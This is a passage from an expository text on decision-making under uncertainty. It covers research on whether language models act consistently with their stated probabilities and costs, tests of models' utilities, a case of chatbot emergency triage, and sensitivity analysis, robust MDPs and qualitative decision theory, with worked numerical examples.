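The other error is changing the probability when only the stakes have changed. Mentioning payoffs typically moved the stated probability by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between a model's answers. A shift like this can make costs count twice. Suppose a model gives a machine a 3% chance of failing, but raises this to 10% when the prompt adds that a breakdown would cost 48,000. The 4% threshold for stopping the machine already accounts for that cost. If the model compares 10% with the threshold, it will stop a machine that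 should keep running, and its action will look consistent with its stated probability. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking for the probability in a conversation that doesn't mention the costs.

When the researchers asked the models to reason through the calculation first, the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with reasoning or a worked example. Neither kind of prompt reliably kept the models from changing their probabilities when the payoffs changed.

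### What training repaired

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples of coherent decisions. In each example, the target probability was the model's own earlier estimate, and the target action was the best one for that estimate. The training never used the true outcomes, so it taught the models to act on their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. A model that thought every student was certain to graduate would have learned to act on that belief.

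The researchers trained one version of each model to answer directly and another to write out the calculation first. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, they held back five of the 20 subjects from training, and in each round they also held back two of the eight ways of describing the payoffs.

The direct version contradicted itself less often than the untrained model in every comparison, and did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. It did worse on new descriptions, and still contradicted itself in 16% to 43% of decisions when the training had included nothing similar. The version that wrote out the calculation did better. With familiar descriptions, it made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models. But when the payoffs took an entirely new form, three of the six models did worse than they had by simply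 reasoning through the problem before training.

Training also made the probabilities more stable. In the direct version, payoffs shifted them by only 2 to 12 points. New descriptions had almost no effect on these shifts, but new subjects made them two to three times as large. A company that trains a small model this way should therefore test its decisions on new descriptions and its probabilities on new subjects.

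### Leaving out a cost

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models decline to decide when a necessary cost is missing. In half the problems, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with the remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. There is no threshold without that cost, so a model should state a probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose.

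Untrained models that answered directly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of problems. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. With reasoning or a worked example, the best score was 87%. After training, Gemma 4 E2B scored 85% when answering directly, and the other five models scored at least 93%.

But when no costs were missing, models that had learned to spot missing costs made worse decisions, contradicting their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained versions of each model. The first looks for missing costs and passes complete problems to the second, which only makes decisions. This gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of problems handled correctly.

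The second model still made mistakes in 2% to 18% of the problems it received. Its task is to compare a probability with the decision threshold. If a model extracted the two costs from the text, a program could make this comparison without error and stop if either cost was blank. The remaining difficulty would be reading the costs correctly, especially when the text describes them indirectly, as the price of an insurance policy or the terms of a trade.

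### Do forced choices reveal a utility function?

All these tests either supplied the utilities or didn't use any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have utilities of their own. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as global poverty falling by 10% or the model receiving a horse, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that the preferences were stable and mostly transitive, and became more coherent as models got larger.

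Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new choices. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, forming what they call a value ladder. For the outcome "a human is happy for ten minutes", the ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that prefers ten minutes of ordinary happiness to some alternative should also prefer ten minutes of intense happiness to that alternative.

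When models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they ordered them with 97% accuracy, but their choices between those steps and the fixed alternatives often contradicted that order. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary by the lab behind the study, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between a person's happiness and saving an alligator's life. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when that happiness rose from "mild" to ordinary, and again when it rose from the level of the person's happiest moment to something even more intense.

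A comparison passed if the model's chance of choosing the ladder outcome did not fall at any of the six steps up. On average, 59.5% of comparisons passed.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

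Reasoning helped five of these six models. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. For some models, the subject of the outcomes mattered more than reasoning or size. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for outcomes about personal freedom.

The test is strict in that a single small dip fails the whole comparison. On average, 77% of comparisons showed a statistically significant trend across the steps, so the models were far from choosing at random. But the test also passes a model that always picks the alligator, however happy the person is, because its chance of choosing the person never falls. Opus 4.6's average curves were nearly flat, so some of its high score probably comes from comparisons in which the ladder made no difference. Such answers are coherent, but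 they provide little evidence of a finely graded utility scale.

Models, like people, express different preferences when asked in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models state with those that their choices imply, and found that the agreement depended heavily on the form of the questions. When models could decline to make the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below because they declined so often. This suggests that models' preferences, like people's, may not meet the completeness condition. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most favoured equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments, but hiding the social context shifted their choices towards maximising the payoff.

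Even a perfectly coherent ranking from such choices would not be enough for a planner, because the choices involve no risk.

### Inferring costs from decisions

A planner's utilities matter when outcomes are uncertain, so another approach is to infer them from choices made under uncertainty. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four models and medical tasks as in their tests of belief. Each model stated a probability of illness and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then looked for the utilities that best explained the choices.

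Suppose a model diagnoses the illness when its stated probability is above 80%, rules it out below 5%, and defers in between. At 80%, deferring must be as bad as a 20% risk of a false alarm, so the loss from deferring is 0.2 times the loss from a false alarm. At 5%, deferring must be as bad as a 5% risk of a miss, so the loss from a miss is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 times the loss from a false alarm. Real choices don't switch at such exact thresholds, so the researchers used the formula for a Boltzmann-rational person from the section on rewards, with expected losses in place of Q values. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

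Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning often have to guess what a person believes, but here the researchers could ask the model. The inferred utilities are therefore reliable only if the model acts on the beliefs it states. Suppose a model has no option to defer and switches to a diagnosis when its stated probability reaches 10%. The method infers that the model treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the belief guiding its choices is 20% at that point, the correct ratio is four.

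The models' choices fitted their inferred costs fairly well. But when Yamin and colleagues asked the models what weights they used, all four gave answers that did not match their decisions. The inferred costs predicted those decisions substantially better than the costs they stated. All four also had trouble adopting costs that the researchers specified. An analyst who wants to know how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm should therefore look at a sample of its decisions before relying on its own description.

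### Emergency triage

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on 576 written cases, of which 64 were clear emergencies. The service sent 48% of the clear emergencies to an emergency department and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused these cases to ask whether the service had failed to recognise the emergencies or had set its threshold for emergency referral too high.

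The researchers couldn't rerun the service because that version is no longer public and its instructions are secret, so they tested several models, including GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly used. The models' stated probabilities that a patient needed emergency care separated emergencies from other cases very well (AUROC 0.95 to 0.99), which suggests that poor diagnosis was not the main problem. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals.

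Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against referring patients explains much of the failure. But lowering the threshold for referral should also send more healthy patients to hospital, so an improvement without more of these referrals suggests that the original decisions also made poor use of the available probabilities. The researchers accept that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, and that it may not have followed any single utility function. The 64 emergencies are variations on a smaller number of written cases, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

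When not told how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, the models all treated missed emergencies as worse, but how much worse depended on the model and how long it reasoned. A hospital that switched to a newer model, or reduced the reasoning to save money, could therefore change its triage policy without noticing. No single weighting is correct, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ones.

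One remedy is to state the cost ratio in the prompt, and the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 100. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratio closely across most of that range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to it with reasoning turned off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but by too little, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold instead of the costs gave similar results. The models did better here than in the earlier study of inferred costs, perhaps because most of them were newer and had only two actions to choose from.

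A model that responds too weakly to the costs it is given can still make the wrong decision. For the machine in the first section, a missed failure costs 24 times as much as a needless stop. If a model is given this ratio but acts as though it were 12, its threshold is 1/13, or 7.7%, instead of 4%. It will then leave the machine running when the chance of failure is 6%, at an extra expected cost of 1,000, even if its probability is correct.

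## How wrong can the numbers be before the plan changes?

A small error in a probability can change the plan even when a much larger one would not. If the machine from the first section cannot be inspected and its true chance of failure is 0.05, stopping it costs 1,900 on average and running it costs 2,400, so the planner should stop it. An engineer who states 0.20 overstates the risk by a factor of four, but the planner still stops the machine because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.04. An engineer who states 0.03 is off by only 0.02, but that estimate is below the threshold, so the planner leaves the machine running, which adds 500 to the expected cost.

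Write p for the true probability and p* for the threshold. An estimate on the same side of p* as the truth costs nothing. An estimate on the wrong side costs

(c_FP + c_FN) · |p − p*| = 50,000 · |p − 0.04|

The formula does not include the estimate, so mistakenly stating 0.03 or 0.001 produces the same loss. The loss is at most 50,000 times the error, because the threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. An error of 0.02 can thus cause a loss of at most 1,000. But if the engineer states 0.03 when the true value is 0.30, the loss is 13,000.

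Planners use sensitivity analysis to find the points where a different action becomes the best. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* examines a method for finding how far a probability estimate would have to move before the best action changes. An analyst can vary the costs too. If the engineer's estimate is 0.20, the planner stops the machine as long as a missed failure costs more than 4 times as much as a needless stop, so the decision is the same whether the ratio is 24 or 15. If the estimate is 0.05, the ratio has to be above 19, so the planner stops the machine at 24 but not at 15.

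### Flat maxima

Some decision theorists have argued that rough numbers are nearly always good enough. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, considered a person who judges which of two objects is brighter, earning one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. They assumed that the person's probability that the first object is brighter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best rule is to choose the first object if this probability is above 1/2, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. Someone who uses a cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4 is still right 69% of the time and earns only about 8% less. Even someone who picks a new cutoff at random for every answer loses less than 12%.

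Expected earnings, plotted against the cutoff, form a curve that is nearly flat around its highest point, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. A wrong cutoff changes the answer only in cases that fall between it and the right cutoff, and in the cases closest to the right cutoff, either answer earns almost the same. The average loss therefore grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

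Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that eliciting exact probabilities and payoffs is unimportant. They found this disturbing for their own profession but reassuring for everyone else, since it helps explain how the world copes with so many bad decisions. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues more optimistically that designers can take advantage of the flatness by choosing whichever model is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

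However, the 8% figure depends on where the scale's zero is set. The same drop in right answers, from 75% to 69%, raises the share of wrong answers by about a quarter, from 25% to 31%. If the person also got 10 cents for turning up, total earnings would fall by only 0.6%.

The error also does unusually little harm in that example because the payoffs are equal. For the machine, if every probability of failure from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the correct threshold of 0.04 gives an average cost of 960 per decision. Raising the threshold by the same 0.25, to 0.29, adds about 1,560, which more than doubles the cost. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards themselves noted that people who make very large decisions should look at the amount lost instead of the percentage, because 1% of a billion dollars is ten million.

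### Large errors in three medical networks

The flat maximum concerns a single cutoff, but a Bayesian network combines hundreds of numbers, whose errors could add up or cancel out. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, tested the effect of such errors on three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. The networks relied mainly on noisy-OR tables and their extensions, so they contained three kinds of number: how common each disease is, how likely a disease is to cause each finding, and how likely each finding is when none of its listed causes is present.

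The researchers added random noise to one kind of number at a time. Noise added directly to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1, so they added it to the logarithm of the odds,

log₁₀[p / (1 − p)]

with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. These errors are huge. Even at the lowest level, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.98 or 0.29. Ten noisy versions for each combination of network, kind of number and noise level made 270 networks, or 273 with the originals.

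The researchers simulated test patients and revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the complaints a patient would volunteer to biopsy results. They scored each network by the average probability it gave to the true state of a disease, present or absent. With all the findings, the original networks scored 0.978. Noise always lowered the score, but by surprisingly little for errors of this size. Errors in the links between diseases and findings did the most harm because they weakened the evidence on average, so the networks missed more diseases.

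Henrion and colleagues concluded that builders should worry more about including the right diseases, findings and connections than about precise numbers. They also expected decisions to be at least as robust as diagnoses, since a diagnosis can change a little without changing the treatment.

### Why the score hides some of the damage

The average probability given to the truth is not a proper score, as Henrion and colleagues acknowledge. It is the same scheme that encouraged experts to exaggerate, as described in the section on their accuracy. In the paper's own example, 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. One system always gives them a probability of 0.7, and another gives them 1 or 0.4 at random. Both score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, because the noisy system's probabilities also average 0.7. The first system does clearly better on the Brier score, and it makes fewer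 wrong decisions if each system treats patients whenever its probability is above 0.5.

| Stated probability | Average probability given to the truth | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 1 or 0.4 at random | 0.58 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Always 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |

The noisy system makes wrong decisions as often as a coin toss would, and the most overconfident system scores best on the study's measure.

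Henrion and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that only the average probability should matter, but this applies to a planner that computes the average itself, and the noisy system acts on whichever single number it has. If a planner assigns equal probability to the chance of disease being 1 or 0.4, it should act as though the chance were 0.7. The noisy system would act on either 1 or 0.4.

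Unequal costs can make the damage much worse. Suppose the machine's true chance of failure is 0.30 and the planner's final estimate has the study's lowest level of noise. The estimate then falls below 0.04 about 16% of the time, and each of these mistakes costs 13,000. The noise therefore adds about 2,000 to an expected cost that would otherwise be 1,400. This example is harsher than the study, where the noise was in the inputs and some errors could cancel out. But it shows that a decision is not automatically more robust than a diagnosis.

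Other features of the study made a finding of robustness more likely. The simulated patients came from the same medical model as the networks, so the noisy versions had the right structure and only the numbers were wrong. The errors were random and independent, whereas overconfident experts tend to err in the same direction. The researchers caution that they did not test systematic biases, and that networks that predict the future may be more sensitive to errors than those that diagnose a present illness.

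Part of their explanation holds despite these objections. A network with plenty of evidence often produces probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a disease, dividing them by ten still leaves a probability of 0.99, and few treatment decisions would change.

### When 0.02 differs from 0.036

The oesophageal cancer network did not turn out to be so robust. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2001), van der Gaag and Renooij varied its 932 probabilities one at a time. A simple formula made this feasible. Whatever the network, the resulting probability depends on a single table entry x as

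f(x) = (a · x + b) / (c · x + d)

so a program needs only a few calculations to find the constants and draw the whole curve. Without any patient data, 206 of the entries had some effect on the stage of the cancer. With a patient's test results entered, the number differed from patient to patient and reached 826.

For each entry, the researchers also worked out how far it could move before a different stage became the most likely. One entry was the chance, set at 0.05, that a CT scan wrongly shows the tumour invading the space between the lungs. For one patient, lowering that chance by 0.002 changed the most likely stage, and might have changed the treatment. For another patient, the chance that a scan wrongly shows cancer in the lungs could have been anything from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage.

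The error of 0.002 matters only if two stages were almost equally likely. Even then, doctors would be only slightly more likely to name the wrong one than the right one. But if the treatments for the two stages carry very different risks, the doctors should not switch treatments at the point where the stages are equally likely, and the planner needs to look at the treatment threshold instead.

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, explained when such sensitivity can occur. Their example is a six-variable network about a fire alarm. When people are reported to be leaving a building but there is no smoke, the network gives a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 65%, and few experts could say with confidence which of those two priors is right.

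The change looks small only because 0.02 and 0.036 are close together on an ordinary scale. The odds nearly double. Write O(x) for the odds of a table entry, x / (1 − x), and O(y) for the odds of the resulting probability, with O′ for the odds after the change. Chan and Darwiche proved that, if the entry belongs to a yes-or-no variable,

|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|

The odds of the result cannot change by a larger factor than the odds of the entry. Changing an entry from 0.50 to 0.52 changes its odds by a factor of only 1.08, but changing one from 0.01 to 0.03 roughly triples them. Entries near 0 and 1 therefore need the most care, especially if the resulting probability is in the middle of the range. A result already near 0 or 1 moves very little on the probability scale, which helps explain the robustness Henrion and colleagues found.

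The rule gives a quick way to check a decision without running the network again. Suppose a network puts the chance of a machine failure at 0.20, and the decision threshold is 0.04. The odds at 0.20 are six times the odds at 0.04, so no single entry can change the decision unless its odds are wrong by a factor of at least six. The true value of a 0.50 entry could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, and the true value of a 0.01 entry could be as high as 0.05, without changing the decision. But if ten entries each have odds that are wrong by a factor of 1.2, and every error pushes the result the same way, the combined factor can reach 6.2, which is enough to change the plan.

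### Errors over a hundred steps

In a long plan, a small error in the success rate of each step can become a large error in the success rate of the whole plan. If a plan has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins everything, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 98% per step, it succeeds only 13% of the time. Suppose completing the plan is worth 100, failing is worth 0 and a safe alternative is worth 25. A planner that believes the rate is 99% when it is 98% will choose the long plan because it calculates an expected value of 37, but the true expected value is 13, about half that of the alternative.

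Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a system can complete half the time is about

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps at 99% and 34 at 98%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the length of a feasible task.

The formula assumes that each step's chance of success stays the same, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with language models that had to keep a running total while looking up one number per turn. Larger models almost never got the first step wrong, but even the best one in this test made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

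Results from longer tasks are mixed, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes in a survey of language-model agents. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the average accuracy of agents' steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B, one of the ten, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where constant reliability would predict 33.0%. However, the ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that constant reliability would predict from their short-task average. Some of that gap comes from averaging over models of different quality.

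A success rate estimated from short trials may be too high for long plans. If mistakes make later ones more likely, the state in the Markov decision process should also record past mistakes.

Being able to recover from failures matters more than a small error in the success rate. Suppose the planner notices each failure and can retry the step once, with the same chance of success. The 100-step plan then succeeds 99% of the time if the success rate per step is 99%, and 96% of the time if it is 98%. The error now lowers the plan's chance of success by only three percentage points, whereas without retries it cut that chance by almost two-thirds.

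### The simulation lemma

For MDPs in general, the simulation lemma limits how far errors in the model can distort the value of a policy. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward, and let ε_T be the largest total error in the probabilities of the next state, added up over all next states. Then the policy's true value and its value in the model differ by at most

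ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

If γ is 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another makes ε_T equal to 0.02, because two probabilities are each off by 0.01. The lemma's error bound is then 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic, because it lets the same probability go astray again at every step. They replaced it with

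1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T / 2))

which gives 49.7 in this example, and proved that no lower limit is possible. The worst case is easy to describe. A machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step that it breaks down for good. Its true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.3. If γ is 0.9, the planner cares much less about the distant future, and the same mistake changes the value by at most 0.8 out of 10.

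A planner that picks the best policy in the wrong model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate another. But it loses nothing if the false 1% risk applies equally to everything the planner can do, since all the values fall and the ranking stays the same. The lemma only bounds the error in the predicted value, so we have to compare policies to find out whether the plan changes.

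*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that the limit cannot be improved, so further progress must come from improving how a program learns its model.

### Checking the numbers that matter

A planner can respond to unreliable numbers by improving the ones that could change the plan, and the value of information measures how much that effort is worth. Suppose an engineer thinks the machine's chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.07. The average is 0.05, so the planner stops the machine, at an expected cost of 1,900. If a further study revealed which figure was right, the planner would run the machine at 0.03 and stop it at 0.07. The expected cost would fall to 1,650, so the study is worth up to 250 per decision. If the candidates were 0.10 and 0.30, the study would be worth nothing, even though the engineer is much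 less sure, because the planner would stop the machine either way.

Analysts can start looking for the important numbers before eliciting any. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) describes a measure that rates one variable's influence on another from the graph alone, giving less weight to longer paths. Once the tables are filled in, analysts can use the slope of each entry's curve to find the most influential entries, as *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) does in medical models.

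But a slope describes only small changes, and varying one number at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors. In an example from *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), two probabilities each have very little effect on the chance of a positive test when varied alone. Which numbers matter can also change from case to case, as it did for the cancer patients, so a hospital can't always check a few entries once and ignore the rest.

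Going back to the expert can bias the estimate. An engineer who hears that the decision depends on whether the chance is above 4% may anchor on that figure, or give an answer that favors the plan they prefer. The elicitor should ask again without mentioning the threshold. Sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a missing cause, because it takes the graph as given.

### Planning for the worst case

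If better numbers are unavailable, a planner can work with ranges. In a robust MDP, each action has a set of possible transition probabilities, written 𝒫(s, a), and the planner assumes the worst of them:

V(s) = R(s) + max_a [ −C(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

A robust MDP adds a minimum over sets of possible transition probabilities to Bellman's equation. If the true probabilities are in those sets, the plan will be worth at least as much on average as the planner calculated. An ordinary MDP gives no such guarantee, and planning with one tends to select actions whose chances of success were overestimated.

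The protection has a drawback. With three actions left, the office robot from the first section could either make up to two attempts to deliver coffee or deliver the mail. The chance of delivering coffee was 30%, but suppose the designer knows only that it is between 20% and 40%.

| Chance of delivering coffee | Value of trying coffee | Value of the mail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.68 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.43 | 2 |
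| 40% | 3.12 | 2 |

The robust robot chooses the mail. This is better by 0.32 if the chance is 20%, but worse by 0.43 if it is 30% and by 1.12 if it is 40%. The downside of caution is easier to see in a factory with 100 machines, each with a chance of failure somewhere between 1% and 20%. A robust planner stops them all. If the true chance is 1%, that costs 198,000, while running them all would have cost 48,000 on average.

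Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, objected that worst-case rules suit a game against a hostile opponent, not random events. His example has three options:

| | Event 1 (20%) | Event 2 (80%) | Worst result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −10 | 20 | −10 | 14 |
| Option 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Option 3 | 100 | −50 | −50 | −20 |

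The worst-case rule picks option 2, which loses money on average, to avoid a possible loss of 10. Minimax regret picks option 3, which is an even worse choice here.

Wendt was equally critical of always maximising the expected value in money, because a run of bad luck can ruin anyone who isn't infinitely rich. He discussed a compromise by Hodges and Lehmann, which scores each option as

β · (expected value) + (1 − β) · (worst result)

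With β at 0.5, the three options score 2, −0.7 and −35, so the rule picks option 1. Wendt suggested adjusting β to the decision-maker's wealth, so that someone close to bankruptcy is more careful. This means β must be elicited too.

The ranges are elicited too, and experts often make them too narrow. The guarantee no longer holds if the true probability lies outside the range, but widening every range to be safe makes the plan more cautious. Many robust planners also assume the worst case separately for each state, which keeps the calculation manageable but produces a plan for the worst case occurring in every state at once. Robust planning is most attractive when one failure would be disastrous and the cautious plan is only slightly worse on average.

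### Keeping a set of probabilities

A planner can also keep a set of probabilities without assuming the worst. Some decision theorists think a set represents what the planner knows better than a single number does when there is little evidence. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and another contains red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or green. No single probability of red for the second urn explains both preferences, but a range from 0 to 1 can.

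One rule for choosing with such a set, called maximality, rejects an option only if another option is better under every probability in the set. If the machine's chance of failure is between 0.10 and 0.30, stopping is better at every value in that range, so the planner can act without a precise estimate. If it is between 0.03 and 0.06, running is better at the low end and stopping is better at the high end, so maximality permits both.

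A human supervisor can learn from this indecision that the evidence doesn't settle the question. An autonomous planner must still choose, because leaving the machine running while it waits for an answer is itself one of the options. It needs a second rule to break the tie, usually one that relies on a single best estimate or assumes the worst case, and these rules bring back the problems that the set was meant to avoid.

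A planner that makes decisions one at a time can also miss a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays 15 if a machine fails and loses 10 if it doesn't, and another pays 15 if it doesn't fail and loses 10 if it does. If the chance of failure is between 0.3 and 0.7, maximality allows the planner to refuse each bet, because each has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range. But accepting both earns 5 whether or not the machine fails. The planner can avoid this by evaluating whole plans instead of separate choices, which takes more computation.

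Large sets are hard to compute with, so programs approximate them. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) shows that small relative errors of ε in the payoffs and δ in the probabilities widen the margin for deciding which options are acceptable by about 2(ε + δ). If both errors are 5%, the margin grows by about 20%. A program that allows for this won't discard an acceptable option, but it will keep more options it should have rejected, and so will more often fail to narrow the choice to one.

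### Deciding without numbers

In the 1990s, several AI researchers began to develop qualitative decision theory, which uses statements people make naturally, such as "I'd rather arrive late than pay for a taxi". People can give reasons for such statements and revise them when their circumstances change, and a planner can use them to explain its advice. A single general preference may also cover thousands of outcomes that nobody would want to score one by one.

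A CP-net (conditional preference network) organises these statements in a graph, much as a Bayesian network organises probabilities. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values, given the values of its parents and with everything else equal. A traveller might prefer flying to taking the train, and want a hire car after a flight but not after a train journey. A program can find the best trip without asking the traveller for any numbers. It goes through the graph from parents to children and chooses the preferred value each time, which gives a flight and a hire car.

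The difficulty starts when the best combination is unavailable. If a customer prefers cheap cars to expensive ones and safe cars to unsafe ones, other things being equal, a CP-net can't rank a cheap unsafe car against an expensive safe one. It also can't represent attitudes to risk. The factory's owner surely prefers a working machine to a broken one, and no stoppage to a stoppage, but these preferences don't determine whether a 5% chance of failure justifies risking a needless stop.

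Probabilities can also be qualitative. In a qualitative probabilistic network, the expert says only whether one variable makes another more or less likely. Two influences in the same direction reinforce each other, but if they conflict, the network doesn't show which is stronger. A finer method sorts probabilities by order of magnitude. Henrion and colleagues compared such a method with ordinary probabilities in a network for diagnosing machine faults, and found little difference in accuracy when faults were rare. This supports using the method for diagnosis in such cases, but it can't distinguish 0.03 from 0.05, which fall on opposite sides of the machine's threshold of 0.04.

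Researchers recognised that qualitative information alone would not settle most practical trade-offs, and many favoured combining it with numerical utilities. A planner can treat qualitative statements as limits on a numerical utility function. If the customer prefers both safety and a low price, the planner can choose a car that is safer and cheaper than all the others without asking further questions. If there is no such car, it can ask about trade-offs, as it would when using minimax regret.
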